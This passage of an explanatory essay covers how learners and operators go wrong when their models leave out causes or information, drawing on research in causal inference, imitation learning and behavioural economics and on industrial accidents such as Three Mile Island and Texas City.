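Whether the model needs repair depends on what it is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model suits a health insurer, which wants to forecast what will happen to patients under the usual care. A hospital deciding on that care needs to know what would happen if the care changed. In the drug example, 67% is also a correct forecast for treated patients, as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way.

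### Learning treatments from hospital records

Some researchers have trained programs to recommend treatments for conditions such as sepsis. Experimenting on patients is usually unethical, so these programs learn from records of what doctors did. But doctors also act on things that may not be in the records, such as how ill a patient looks.

Suppose a program learns from the drug data without severity. It will recommend that nobody receive the drug, and if the hospital adopts this recommendation, survival will fall from 72.5% to 67.5%. A natural check would miss this harm because it uses the same records as the program, which lack severity. The check looks at the patients whose doctors happened not to give them the drug. Of those patients, 78% survived, compared with 72.5% of all patients, so the program would seem to improve survival by 5.5 points.

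The hospital may not discover its mistake, because a drug that nobody receives produces no new data. It would be better off if its doctors could not judge severity either and occasionally tried the drug on patients at random. The treated and untreated patients would then be alike, so comparing them would be fair. The bias arises because the doctors who produced the data could see how ill the patients were and the people analysing the data could not. This is one reason the damage depends on where the data come from. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, derives upper limits on the loss when people adjust for the wrong variables. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, note that the loss differs greatly depending on whether people's own actions generate the data they learn from.

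### Copying the brake light

A program that learns by imitation can go wrong even when its observations include everything the expert used. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from a video of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, without using any information about pedestrians. When it drives the car itself, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. Covering the dashboard during training removes the problem.

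Unlike the robots that copied a teacher with better sight, which lacked information the teacher had, this student has too much information and no model of where it comes from. The mistake is hard to detect from recordings. If a driver starts or stops braking about once in 50 video frames, a program that always repeats the driver's last action is right 98% of the time. But when the program drives, it repeats its own last action, so it never starts to brake. On more recordings of the same driver, its rule would still appear to work.

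De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks, including the video game Pong. They gave one program the normal observations and another the same observations plus the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the video games. The second program needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the first, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than the first program but played worse.

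Wang and colleagues ran an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A program that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But the program without the path drove almost twice as far and had about half as many collisions, though the results varied widely. Memory usually helps a decision maker who can't see the whole state, but a record of the past also contains the expert's recent actions, and copying those is easier than learning the reasons for them.

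De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to let the program experiment. They train a single network to act on any subset of its inputs. Each subset is a guess about what causes the expert's actions, and 30 inputs give about a billion subsets. They then have the program act on some of these guesses and fit a simple statistical model to the rewards to choose which inputs to keep. This took tens of trial runs in two of the simpler tasks. In one of them, a rival method needed about 1,500. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the number.

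The method works less well if each input mixes several features of the scene, and asking an expert for advice instead of using rewards did not work in the video games. The researchers also added the misleading information themselves, so they did not show that the method works on a real road.

Later methods use other kinds of help:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with programs that repeat the expert's last action. Since its designers know which false clue to remove, the program can learn from recordings alone.
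- *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting position of the task to find out which observations are misleading, and then hides them from the program.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people look to steer the program towards the things that matter. It also improved the results of OREO, an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training.

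These methods all need something that ordinary recordings lack, such as a chance to experiment, the direction of a person's gaze or prior knowledge of the false clue. The problem persists in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until somebody moves one of them.

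Programs that learn what people want can make the same mistake. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which programs had to infer the goal of each of three robot tasks from people's choices between pairs of examples. Even with many choices to learn from, the programs mistook things that tended to accompany the goal for the goal itself.

### The best fit within a wrong model

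*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes what people end up believing when they learn by Bayes' rule, their actions affect what they observe, and the truth is not among the possibilities in their model. The name refers to John Nash, who defined the standard equilibrium of game theory, and Robert Berk, a statistician who studied learning with wrong models in the 1960s.

Bayes' rule rewards a version of the model for giving high probability to what happens. The relevant measure of its fit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

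K(θ) = average of ln [true probability of the observation / its probability according to θ]

Here θ stands for one version of the model, and K is zero if that version gives the right probabilities and positive otherwise. After t observations, the evidence favours version 1 over version 2 by odds of roughly e^(t(K₂ − K₁)) to 1. If K₂ − K₁ is 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 after 100 observations. The learner therefore becomes almost certain of the version with the lowest K, even if that version is wrong.

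The average in K depends on what she does, since she mostly sees the results of the actions she takes most often. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that satisfies two conditions for some belief:

- Every action she takes is the best one according to her belief.
- Her belief includes only the versions of her model with the lowest K, given how often she takes each action.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a seller who has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. She sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. She should always charge 2, which earns her 68 on average, while charging 10 earns 20. She believes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, plus some random variation. The line that fits is 42 − 4 × price, but her model allows only values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. Here, the values of a and b with the lowest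 K are those that give the smallest average squared error in predicted sales, weighted by how often she charges each price.

| What she charges | Best-fitting line | Revenue she expects at 2 | Revenue she expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | for example, 37 − 3.5 × price | 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 weeks out of 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts her sales perfectly and makes a price of 10 look even better. If she always charges 10, the data make 2 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 weeks out of 36 and 10 in the other, because the two prices then look equally good.

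Her actual average revenue in this equilibrium matches the 66.7 she expects, so her total revenue gives her no reason to doubt her model. She could find the error by looking at the weeks when she charges 10, in which she expects to sell 6.7 units on average but sells 2. The theory assumes she never tests her model this way. Her loss here is small, about 2% of the best possible revenue, because she rarely charges the wrong price.

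In another of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so an unusually good one tends to be followed by a worse one. The instructor's model leaves out luck, so she attributes every change to what she said. If she praises all the above-average performances and criticizes the rest, performances fall by about 0.8 standard deviations after praise and rise by the same amount after criticism. More experience confirms her view that criticism works. If she incurs a penalty for unfair feedback equal to twice the performance's distance from the average, in equilibrium she will criticize about 81% of performances, although only half are below average.

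A wrong model can also lead to the right decision. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, the tax rate rises with income. Someone who thinks her average rate applies to each extra pound works too much. Someone who wrongly believes that extra income is taxed at one constant rate, but estimates that rate from her own tax bills, works exactly the right amount. Her decision depends only on the rate around the income she actually earns, and her estimate is correct there.

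Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They did not prove that it always settles down.

### Wrong causal diagrams

In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2014), the economist Ran Spiegler models people who misunderstand what causes what. He represents their beliefs as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A person uses data to estimate the probability of each variable given its direct causes in her diagram, then multiplies these probabilities together. Her estimates are correct, so her mistakes come from arrows she has left out or drawn the wrong way round.

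One of Spiegler's examples, which he adapted from the economist Thomas Sargent, concerns a central bank that leaves out the public's expectations. With some illustrative numbers, unemployment in percent is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

plus random variation. The bank wants to keep the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment low. The public sees the bank's policy and expects the inflation that it will produce, so inflation brings no lasting reduction in unemployment. The best policy is zero inflation. But the bank's diagram does not connect expectations to anything else, so the bank in effect treats them as fixed at their usual level.

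The bank then settles on inflation of 2.5%. It thinks cutting inflation to zero would raise unemployment to 6.25%, when unemployment would actually stay at 5% on average. Orphanides blamed the inflation of the 1970s on poor data, but this bank makes its mistake with perfect data.

Such errors can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a calculation by Eliaz and others about medical research. Suppose that eating salt has no correlation with how long people live. Researchers rarely have time to wait for deaths, so they measure blood pressure and assume a chain from salt to blood pressure to length of life. They then estimate the correlation between salt and length of life by multiplying the two correlations along the chain. Because the true correlation is zero, the squares of those two correlations can add up to at most 1, so both can be as high as about 0.71. The estimate would then be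 0.5. Researchers who can choose several intermediate measures can produce a false correlation as close to 1 as they like.

A wrong diagram can still produce unbiased forecasts. Spiegler (2016), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, proved that a person's forecasts are free of systematic bias in every situation exactly when her diagram is "perfect", meaning that whenever two variables have arrows to the same third one, an arrow also joins those two. Choosing an action is more demanding. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that only the true diagram guarantees correct predictions for every possible intervention, although a wrong one may be good enough for the few actions a person can take.

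Extra arrows in a diagram cause no bias if the data are unlimited, but each one adds something to estimate. People with little data therefore have a reason to keep their diagrams simple, even though this increases the risk of leaving out an arrow that matters.

### When extra information does harm

Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt holds only if the decision maker's model is right. Suppose the tiger player can listen for free and can walk away with nothing instead of opening a door. If she doesn't listen, she walks away. Now suppose somebody has swapped her left and right earphones, a possibility her model does not include. After two sounds on the left, she opens the right-hand door and expects to gain 6.7 points, but the tiger is behind that door 97% of the time, so she loses 96.7 points on average.

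This can happen without false signals. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, describes a dieter who can take a worthless supplement. Good health is worth 1 to her, and she is healthy half the time whatever she does. Suppose taking the supplement subtracts 0.3 from her payoff. If she compares her health with and without it, she will find no difference, stop taking it and average 0.5.

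Now give her an accurate blood test as well. The level of a certain chemical is abnormal only when she is ill and has not taken the supplement. Both illness and the supplement affect the chemical, but she thinks that the supplement affects the chemical and that the chemical affects her health. If she takes the supplement on a fraction q of days, her reasoning has three steps:

1. The supplement raises the chance of a normal test from 1/2 to 1.
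2. She is healthy with probability 1 / (1 + q) when the test is normal, and never when it is abnormal.
3. The supplement therefore seems to raise her chance of good health by 0.5 / (1 + q).

If she never takes it, the apparent benefit is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so she starts. If she always takes it, the apparent benefit is only 0.25, so she stops. She settles at q = 2/3, where the apparent benefit is exactly 0.3. The free and accurate test has therefore reduced her average payoff by 0.2, to 0.5 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.3.

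She could correct her mistake by going back to the direct comparison. One possible reason she doesn't, from Spiegler's 2014 paper, is that her data may never show the supplement and her health together. Some records might list supplement use and test results, while others list test results and health. If she uses the test result to fill the gaps in each record, the completed table will agree perfectly with her diagram, so searching it won't reveal her mistake.

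## Do people notice what their picture leaves out?

Incomplete records may explain the dieter's mistake, but people also leave things out when the facts are available to them. Psychologists and economists have observed people ignoring numbers they knew a computer was not showing them, and even orders they had placed themselves a few weeks earlier.

### Branches missing from a diagram

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to show how a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people one for a car that will not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch. Other groups received the same diagram with three of the six named branches removed.

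Someone who noticed that branches were missing from the diagram would assign those failures to "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram assigned only 7.8% of failures to that branch. Adding their estimates for the removed branches to this figure gives the share that people who saw the shortened diagram should have assigned to it.

| Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
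|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People moved only about 16% of the missing probability in the first case and 28% in the second, and gave the rest to the branches they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when three other branches disappeared, although nothing about cars had changed.

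Professional mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing, so ignorance about cars can't fully explain this. *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) suggested that people may interpret the remaining branches more broadly, for instance by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. Someone who does this has not forgotten the starter, so the table probably overstates how much people forget. A mechanic who used the estimates to decide what to check first would still spend too long on the battery.

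### Numbers that are not on the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, told participants exactly how information might be hidden from them, which avoided the difficulty of deciding what someone with a pruned fault tree should have thought of. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants could earn more money by estimating the average accurately. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. It added numbers from the other side only if fewer than three of the remaining numbers were on that side.

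Suppose a participant sees 150, guesses high, and then sees 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers are missing, and both must be below 100, because otherwise the computer would have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The four visible numbers average 130. The 74 participants who faced this problem gave a median estimate of 120. A comparison group of 38 people saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their median estimate was 110.

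Most people's answers fit either full correction for the missing numbers or none, although a median of 120 might suggest that people correct halfway. Enke worked out which rule best fitted each person's eight answers, using 224 people from this version and two similar ones. For 60% of them, the best fit was either the correct calculation or a plain average of the visible numbers. The answers were noisy, and only 53% followed any one rule in at least three of the eight tasks, but 87% of those who did used one of these two rules.

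All the participants had passed a quiz on how the computer chose what to show, so they knew enough to correct for the missing numbers. They may have found the correction too difficult, or the missing numbers may never have come to mind. To separate these explanations, Enke ran a version in which the computer hid four of eight numbers at random. The participants then only had to count each missing number as 100, but they ignored the missing numbers about as often as before.

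He also varied how hard the visible numbers were to add up. In one version, every number above 100 was 130. In another, they were a mixture such as 104, 128 and 148. For participants who had guessed high, every missing number was 70 in both versions, so the correction was equally easy. The median participant made the correction when the visible numbers were all 130, but participants neglected the missing numbers considerably more with the mixture. Adding up the visible numbers apparently left them less attention for the missing ones. An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half, which also suggests that many participants could make the correction once they thought of it.

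### Why feedback may not help

In another version of the experiment, 75 participants first completed six practice tasks and learnt the true averages. They then ignored missing numbers as much as everyone else. But each true average also reflected luck in the draw, so six tasks gave them little chance to recognize a consistent error.

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave people 200 rounds of feedback on a different problem. They told participants that 15% of projects succeed and that a test gives the right verdict on 80% of projects. When the test is positive, the chance of success is

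0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41

Many people answer 80%, because they leave out how rare success is. After each round, the participants learnt whether the project had succeeded, so they could have corrected their answers by counting. At the end of the experiment, they were still too optimistic on average after a positive test. A second group received neither the 15% nor the 80%, had to learn from the results alone, and ended up closer to the right answer.

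The two figures were accurate and free, but people who received them ended up worse off, as the dieter did after the blood test. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel attribute this to confidence. Participants who thought they had already calculated the answer paid less attention to the results, while those without the figures had to rely on the results.

### Half of the arguments

Enke's participants could work out what was missing, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested people who had much less to go on. The participants, 1,261 Americans recruited online, read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and only the three arguments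 for one side.

The readers with about half of the information judged it just as adequate as the control group judged theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. They also felt equally competent to decide, but their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read. About 88% of those who had read only the case for a merger recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. The readers with half of the information were also more confident in their recommendations, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 in the control group.

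Half of the one-sided readers then saw the remaining arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these readers would keep their original recommendations, and about two-thirds did. But enough switched that the groups' overall support for a merger became indistinguishable from the control group's. Few readers can have had strong views about an imaginary school beforehand, so this result may not apply to subjects people already have strong views about. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast it with earlier research on capital punishment, in which people resisted evidence against their existing opinions.

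"Illusion" is a strong word for what these readers experienced. Nothing in the article told them that three arguments were missing, although a reader might have guessed that there was also a case against merging. The adequacy scale also asked whether the information was relevant and trustworthy, which half of an article can be. When the researchers asked directly, readers in every group said they had some open questions, and on average they rated their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100. They thought they knew enough to make a recommendation that would harm nobody if it was bad, but they evidently didn't think they knew everything.

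People can often ask for more information before they decide. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 American undergraduates diagnose imaginary patients. After seeing a patient's first symptoms and making a diagnosis, the students could ask to see more symptoms at no charge. One group received no medical information, a second studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout.

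The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes asked in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. They were also the most overconfident. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for students without a sheet and 12 for those who kept it.

A little knowledge may therefore discourage people from looking further, but the experiment does not show that it made their diagnoses worse. When students could choose whether to see more symptoms, all three groups were about equally accurate, and seeing more did not measurably improve accuracy. The students who kept the sheet could also look things up, which is different from knowing more. Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses only after analysing the data, so an independent replication would be useful.

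### Orders that are already on the way

Players in the *beer distribution game* overlook a fact that they themselves create. Four people play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they ship beer to the next player down the chain and order more from the next one up, while the factory decides how much to brew. Beer arrives several weeks after a player orders it. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed to a customer. The retailer's customers want four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week onwards, but only the retailer sees this demand directly.

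John Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, described the players' orders with a simple rule:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × orders on the way)

Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of her outstanding orders that she takes into account, so at β = 0 she forgets them all. Suppose she is eight cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If she orders eight extra cases every week until the first delivery arrives, she will have ordered 32 extra cases to cover a shortage of eight.

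Sterman estimated the rule for 44 players in 11 games. The average β was 0.34, so a typical player counted only about a third of the beer she had already ordered. The average team's costs were $2,028, ten times the $204 of a simulated team using the best settings of the same rule. Orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never wanted more than eight. Afterwards, many players blamed the swings on customers, whose demand had changed only once.

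Players had reasons to be cautious, since most could not see what customers were buying and nobody knew what the other players would do. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman (2014) removed the first uncertainty by keeping customer demand constant and telling everyone what it was. Orders still fluctuated, and players still undercounted the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Some of the extra ordering may have been insurance against teammates' mistakes, but a player who wants insurance can set a higher target for her stock, and she still needs to count what she has already ordered.

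### How inattention confirms itself

People might notice more in work they have done for years than students do in a laboratory game that lasts about an hour. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia who had an average of 18 years' experience. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later.

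Of the 489 farmers in the survey, 86% could not say how large their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1% or 2% could not answer similar questions about the distances between lines or between pods. Hanna and colleagues then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers to find out how much these choices mattered.

For 65 of the farmers, the researchers grouped each farmer's cut pods by size (small, medium or large) and compared the yields. They estimated that the typical farmer would earn about 7% more by switching to his best size from his average one, and 23% more by switching from his worst. The other 52 farmers tried a wider range of sizes, and their estimated gain from moving away from the usual average was 38%, with a confidence interval from 24% to 59%. These are projections from the trial harvests at past prices. Nobody measured the farmers' later incomes, and prices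 might fall if everyone grew more.

The farmers were much closer to the best spacing. Most already left about 15 centimetres between pods, and for 80% of them that worked better than 20 centimetres, the only alternative in the trial.

Hanna and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which paying attention takes effort. A farmer could watch dozens of things, so he watches only those he thinks are likely enough to matter. Suppose that keeping track of pod size costs him 2 a season in time and trouble. If size matters, the best size would bring him an extra 30 next season, or 28 after the effort of tracking it again. Keeping track is worthwhile if his probability that size matters, multiplied by 28, is greater than 2, which means a probability of at least about 7%. A farmer who puts it at 5% will not bother. (The figures are illustrative.)

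At harvest, he knows how much seaweed he has but not which pod sizes produced it. He therefore can't learn from his results that size matters, and next season he still puts the probability at 5%, so his inattention is self-confirming. He knows that pods come in different sizes, and because he cuts them carelessly, he runs a small experiment with different sizes every season, but he doesn't record the sizes.

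People can sensibly ignore details that are not worth the effort. In economists' usual models of *rational inattention*, they know which details those are, so they never lose more by ignoring something than the effort they save. The farmer in this example saves an effort of 2 a season but gives up 30, so these models do not justify his inattention. His decision is reasonable given his beliefs, but those beliefs may be badly wrong, and the model behind the example sets no upper limit on how much he can lose.

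The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and recording in the trials, and they had access to all the raw figures. Yet the researchers found no significant change in their pod size afterwards, compared with farmers who had not taken part, which suggests that the problem was not just a lack of data. The researchers then gave each participant a table of the results from his own plot, with the best size highlighted, and talked him through it. About two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by 16 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Spacing did not change, as one would expect if most farmers already had it right.

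The measured change in pod size was small, and the statistical evidence for it is weak (p = 0.14 in the stricter of two analyses). After the summaries, participants' pods were about 7 grams heavier than if they had followed the comparison group's trend. Pods had become lighter in both groups since the first survey, so participants had mostly reduced their pods by less than the others. The average understates the response, because the summaries advised some farmers to cut smaller pods. The evidence that farmers reacted more to the summary than to the trial itself is stronger (p = 0.003 and 0.015 in the two analyses).

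The summary may have worked for reasons other than attention. It came with a personal visit and a recommendation, and the farmers knew during the trial that it was coming, so some may have waited for it. But only about 10% of farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of a government or charity, while about 40% said they would respond to results from other plots. Hanna and colleagues also considered whether the farmers were unable to feel differences in size or do the arithmetic. The range of sizes on a typical plot was about a third of the average pod's weight, a difference people can easily feel, and poor arithmetic should have led to bad spacing too. Their best evidence is that the farmers did badly on the input they could not describe and well on the one they could. With only two inputs to compare, this supports the model but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

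Spacing may have been easier to learn than pod size because it is still visible at harvest, when the farmer sees the yield. By then the pods have grown, and he would have to remember their original size. A farmer is also more likely to overlook something important when there are more inputs. If each input has a one-in-five chance of being important, and he recognizes nine out of ten important ones, the chance that he overlooks at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, with 20 inputs and 87% with 100.

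Experience with something similar can also direct attention to the wrong things. Hanna and colleagues retell the story of farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. Bullocks have no filters, and the farmers did not clean the tractors' air filters or replace their oil filters, despite a consultant's advice. The tractors soon broke down. Bullocks do need protection from the cold, and in cold weather the farmers put blankets over the tractors' hoods, which can make an engine overheat.

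## How have operators of complex systems misjudged them from their instruments?

Trained operators with hundreds of instruments can make the same kind of mistake as the farmers who put blankets over their tractors, following a rule that had worked for bullocks. Early on 28 March 1979, the crew of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania followed a rule they had learnt for one kind of leak. The plant had a different kind, in which an important gauge moves the opposite way, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

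### Too much water or too little

The reactor heated water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank connected to the reactor's pipes, called the pressurizer, held water with steam above it, and the steam kept the pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank let some steam out. If that valve stuck open, the crew could close a second one, the block valve, on the same outlet.

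The crew needed to know whether water covered the core, but the plant had no gauge for that. They relied on the water level in the pressurizer, which is a good substitute as long as liquid fills the rest of the system.

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically, all within about ten seconds and all as designed. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it.

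| Time since the pumps stopped | Reading | What the crew concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The power to the relief valve is off | The valve has closed | Left the block valve open |
| 2 to 5 minutes | The pressurizer level is rising | The system has plenty of water and may overfill | Shut one of two emergency pumps and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| After about 6 minutes | The level is still high | There is still too much water | Drained coolant from the system |
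| 74 to 101 minutes | The main coolant pumps are shaking | The pumps or pipes may break | Stopped two pumps, then the other two |

The water level in the pressurizer was rising because the reactor was losing water. As steam escaped through the valve, the pressure fell until the hot water around the core began to boil. The bubbles took up room and pushed water into the pressurizer. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped from the system, more than a third of its capacity.

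The emergency pumps had started automatically and were delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been minor. But they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. Their training had also led them to expect that a leak would make the water level fall.

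With that expectation, a high gauge reading became evidence against a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator thinks there is a 50% chance of a leak, and expects to see a high level in 5% of leaks and in half of the cases without one. If he sees a high level and applies Bayes' rule correctly, he will lower his probability of a leak to about 9%. If he knew that a leak at the top of the tank produces a high level 90% of the time, the same rule and the same reading would lead him to raise it to about 64%.

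### The signs of an open valve

Two of the crew's other instruments were together enough to show that the water was boiling. *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published eight days after the accident, includes a chronology. It gives a steady pressure of about 1,015 pounds per square inch and a temperature of about 550°F from 20 to 60 minutes into the accident. Water at that pressure boils at about 548°F. But to see this, someone had to compare both readings with a table of boiling points.

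Several other signs pointed to a leak, and some to the valve itself:

- The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, reaching 285°F.
- At 4:11, an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor.
- At 4:15, a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the valve's discharge.
- At 4:20, instruments counted more neutrons than normal from the core, a sign of steam bubbles in the water.
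- From about 5:00, the coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam as well as water.

The hot pipe was the most direct evidence that the relief valve was open, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of this. But the pipe usually ran close to 200°F because one of the valves leaked slightly, and the relief valve's opening a few seconds into the accident would have heated it further. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered a reading of about 230°F and put it down to leftover heat. Because the plant had tolerated the small leak, a high pipe temperature had become only weak evidence of an open valve.

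The crew also had to pick these signs out of more than 100 alarms that went off within minutes. One operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A senior engineer who arrived at about 4:45 noticed that the pressure was low while the level was high. He had never seen that combination before and did not know what had caused it.

It is still unclear who worked out that the relief valve was open, or whether anyone did. In a telephone conference shortly after 6:00, Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. Someone checked and reported that it was. The operators had closed it at 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Histories often credit Brian Mehler, a supervisor arriving for the next shift. Edward Frederick, an operator, testified that an arriving supervisor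 had suggested closing the block valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the crew still misjudged the reactor's condition and waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps back up. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

### The same fault at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. According to NRC records, the valve stuck because a relay was missing from its control circuit. Another NRC document reports that the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

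Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew also saw the level rise and turned off the emergency pumps. All five licensed operators involved either took part in that decision or went along with it. The two accidents were almost identical for about 20 minutes, until Derivan realised what was happening and his crew stopped the loss of water. Even after they understood why the level had gone off the scale, they were reluctant to restart the pumps, because the gauge still read high and they had learnt never to overfill the tank.

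Davis-Besse's crew recognized the fault earlier, but their plant was also running at 9% of full power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island, so its fuel gave off much less heat after the shutdown. They could have taken longer to find the fault and still done less damage than occurred at Three Mile Island. With only one crew at each plant, nobody can say how much of the quicker diagnosis was due to skill and how much to luck.

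Derivan distinguishes two kinds of leak. If water leaks from the pipes, the pressure and the water level both fall, and the operators' rule about the pumps works. If steam leaks from the top of the pressurizer, the pressure falls but the water level rises. The manufacturer trained operators thoroughly for the first kind of leak but not for the second, and an operator who broke the rule would fail the certification exam.

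On 1 November 1977, an engineer at the manufacturer named Kelly wrote a memo pointing out that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped the pumps without regard to the pressure, and suggested new guidelines. Nine days later, a colleague named Walters replied that the operators had acted correctly given their training. He assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had not done so at Davis-Besse. The crew at Three Mile Island never learnt of Kelly's warning.

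### The orders of April 1979

Within days, the NRC issued *Bulletin 79-05A* (5 April), which required plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to teach operators not to judge how much water was in the reactor from the pressurizer level alone. On 14 April, *Bulletin 79-06A* (NRC, 1979) set similar requirements for plants with Westinghouse reactors. These plants had to list the readings that could reveal an open relief valve, such as the temperature of the discharge pipe and the pressure in the tank it led to. They also had to direct operators to close the block valve if the relief valve stayed open after the pressure had dropped below the point at which it should have closed.

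Both bulletins changed the rule for the emergency pumps. One option was to keep them on until they had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators would then use temperature and pressure to infer what no gauge measured. At Three Mile Island, where the water was already boiling, this rule would have kept the pumps on.

Some machines were designed around the same false assumption that the crew made. At certain Westinghouse plants, the emergency system started automatically only if the pressure and the level were both low. A steam leak could keep the level high, which would prevent the system from starting. The NRC ordered these plants to make the system start on low pressure alone.

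The NRC's later *Issue 125* notes that all reactors of this type now have a microphone-like sensor on the discharge pipe, which lets operators check whether the valve has closed.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot tower that separated light from heavy liquids. Again, the operators did not know a liquid level, this time the one in the tower. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, reconstructed the morning's events in the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

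The tower's gauge measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. The written procedure called for filling the tower until the gauge read 50%. Operators usually filled it well beyond that, because the level tended to drop during a restart and running out of liquid could damage the furnace. The night shift stopped at a reading of 99%. The day shift's control-room operator then closed the outlet, believing he had been instructed to, and pumped in more liquid for about three hours.

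| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

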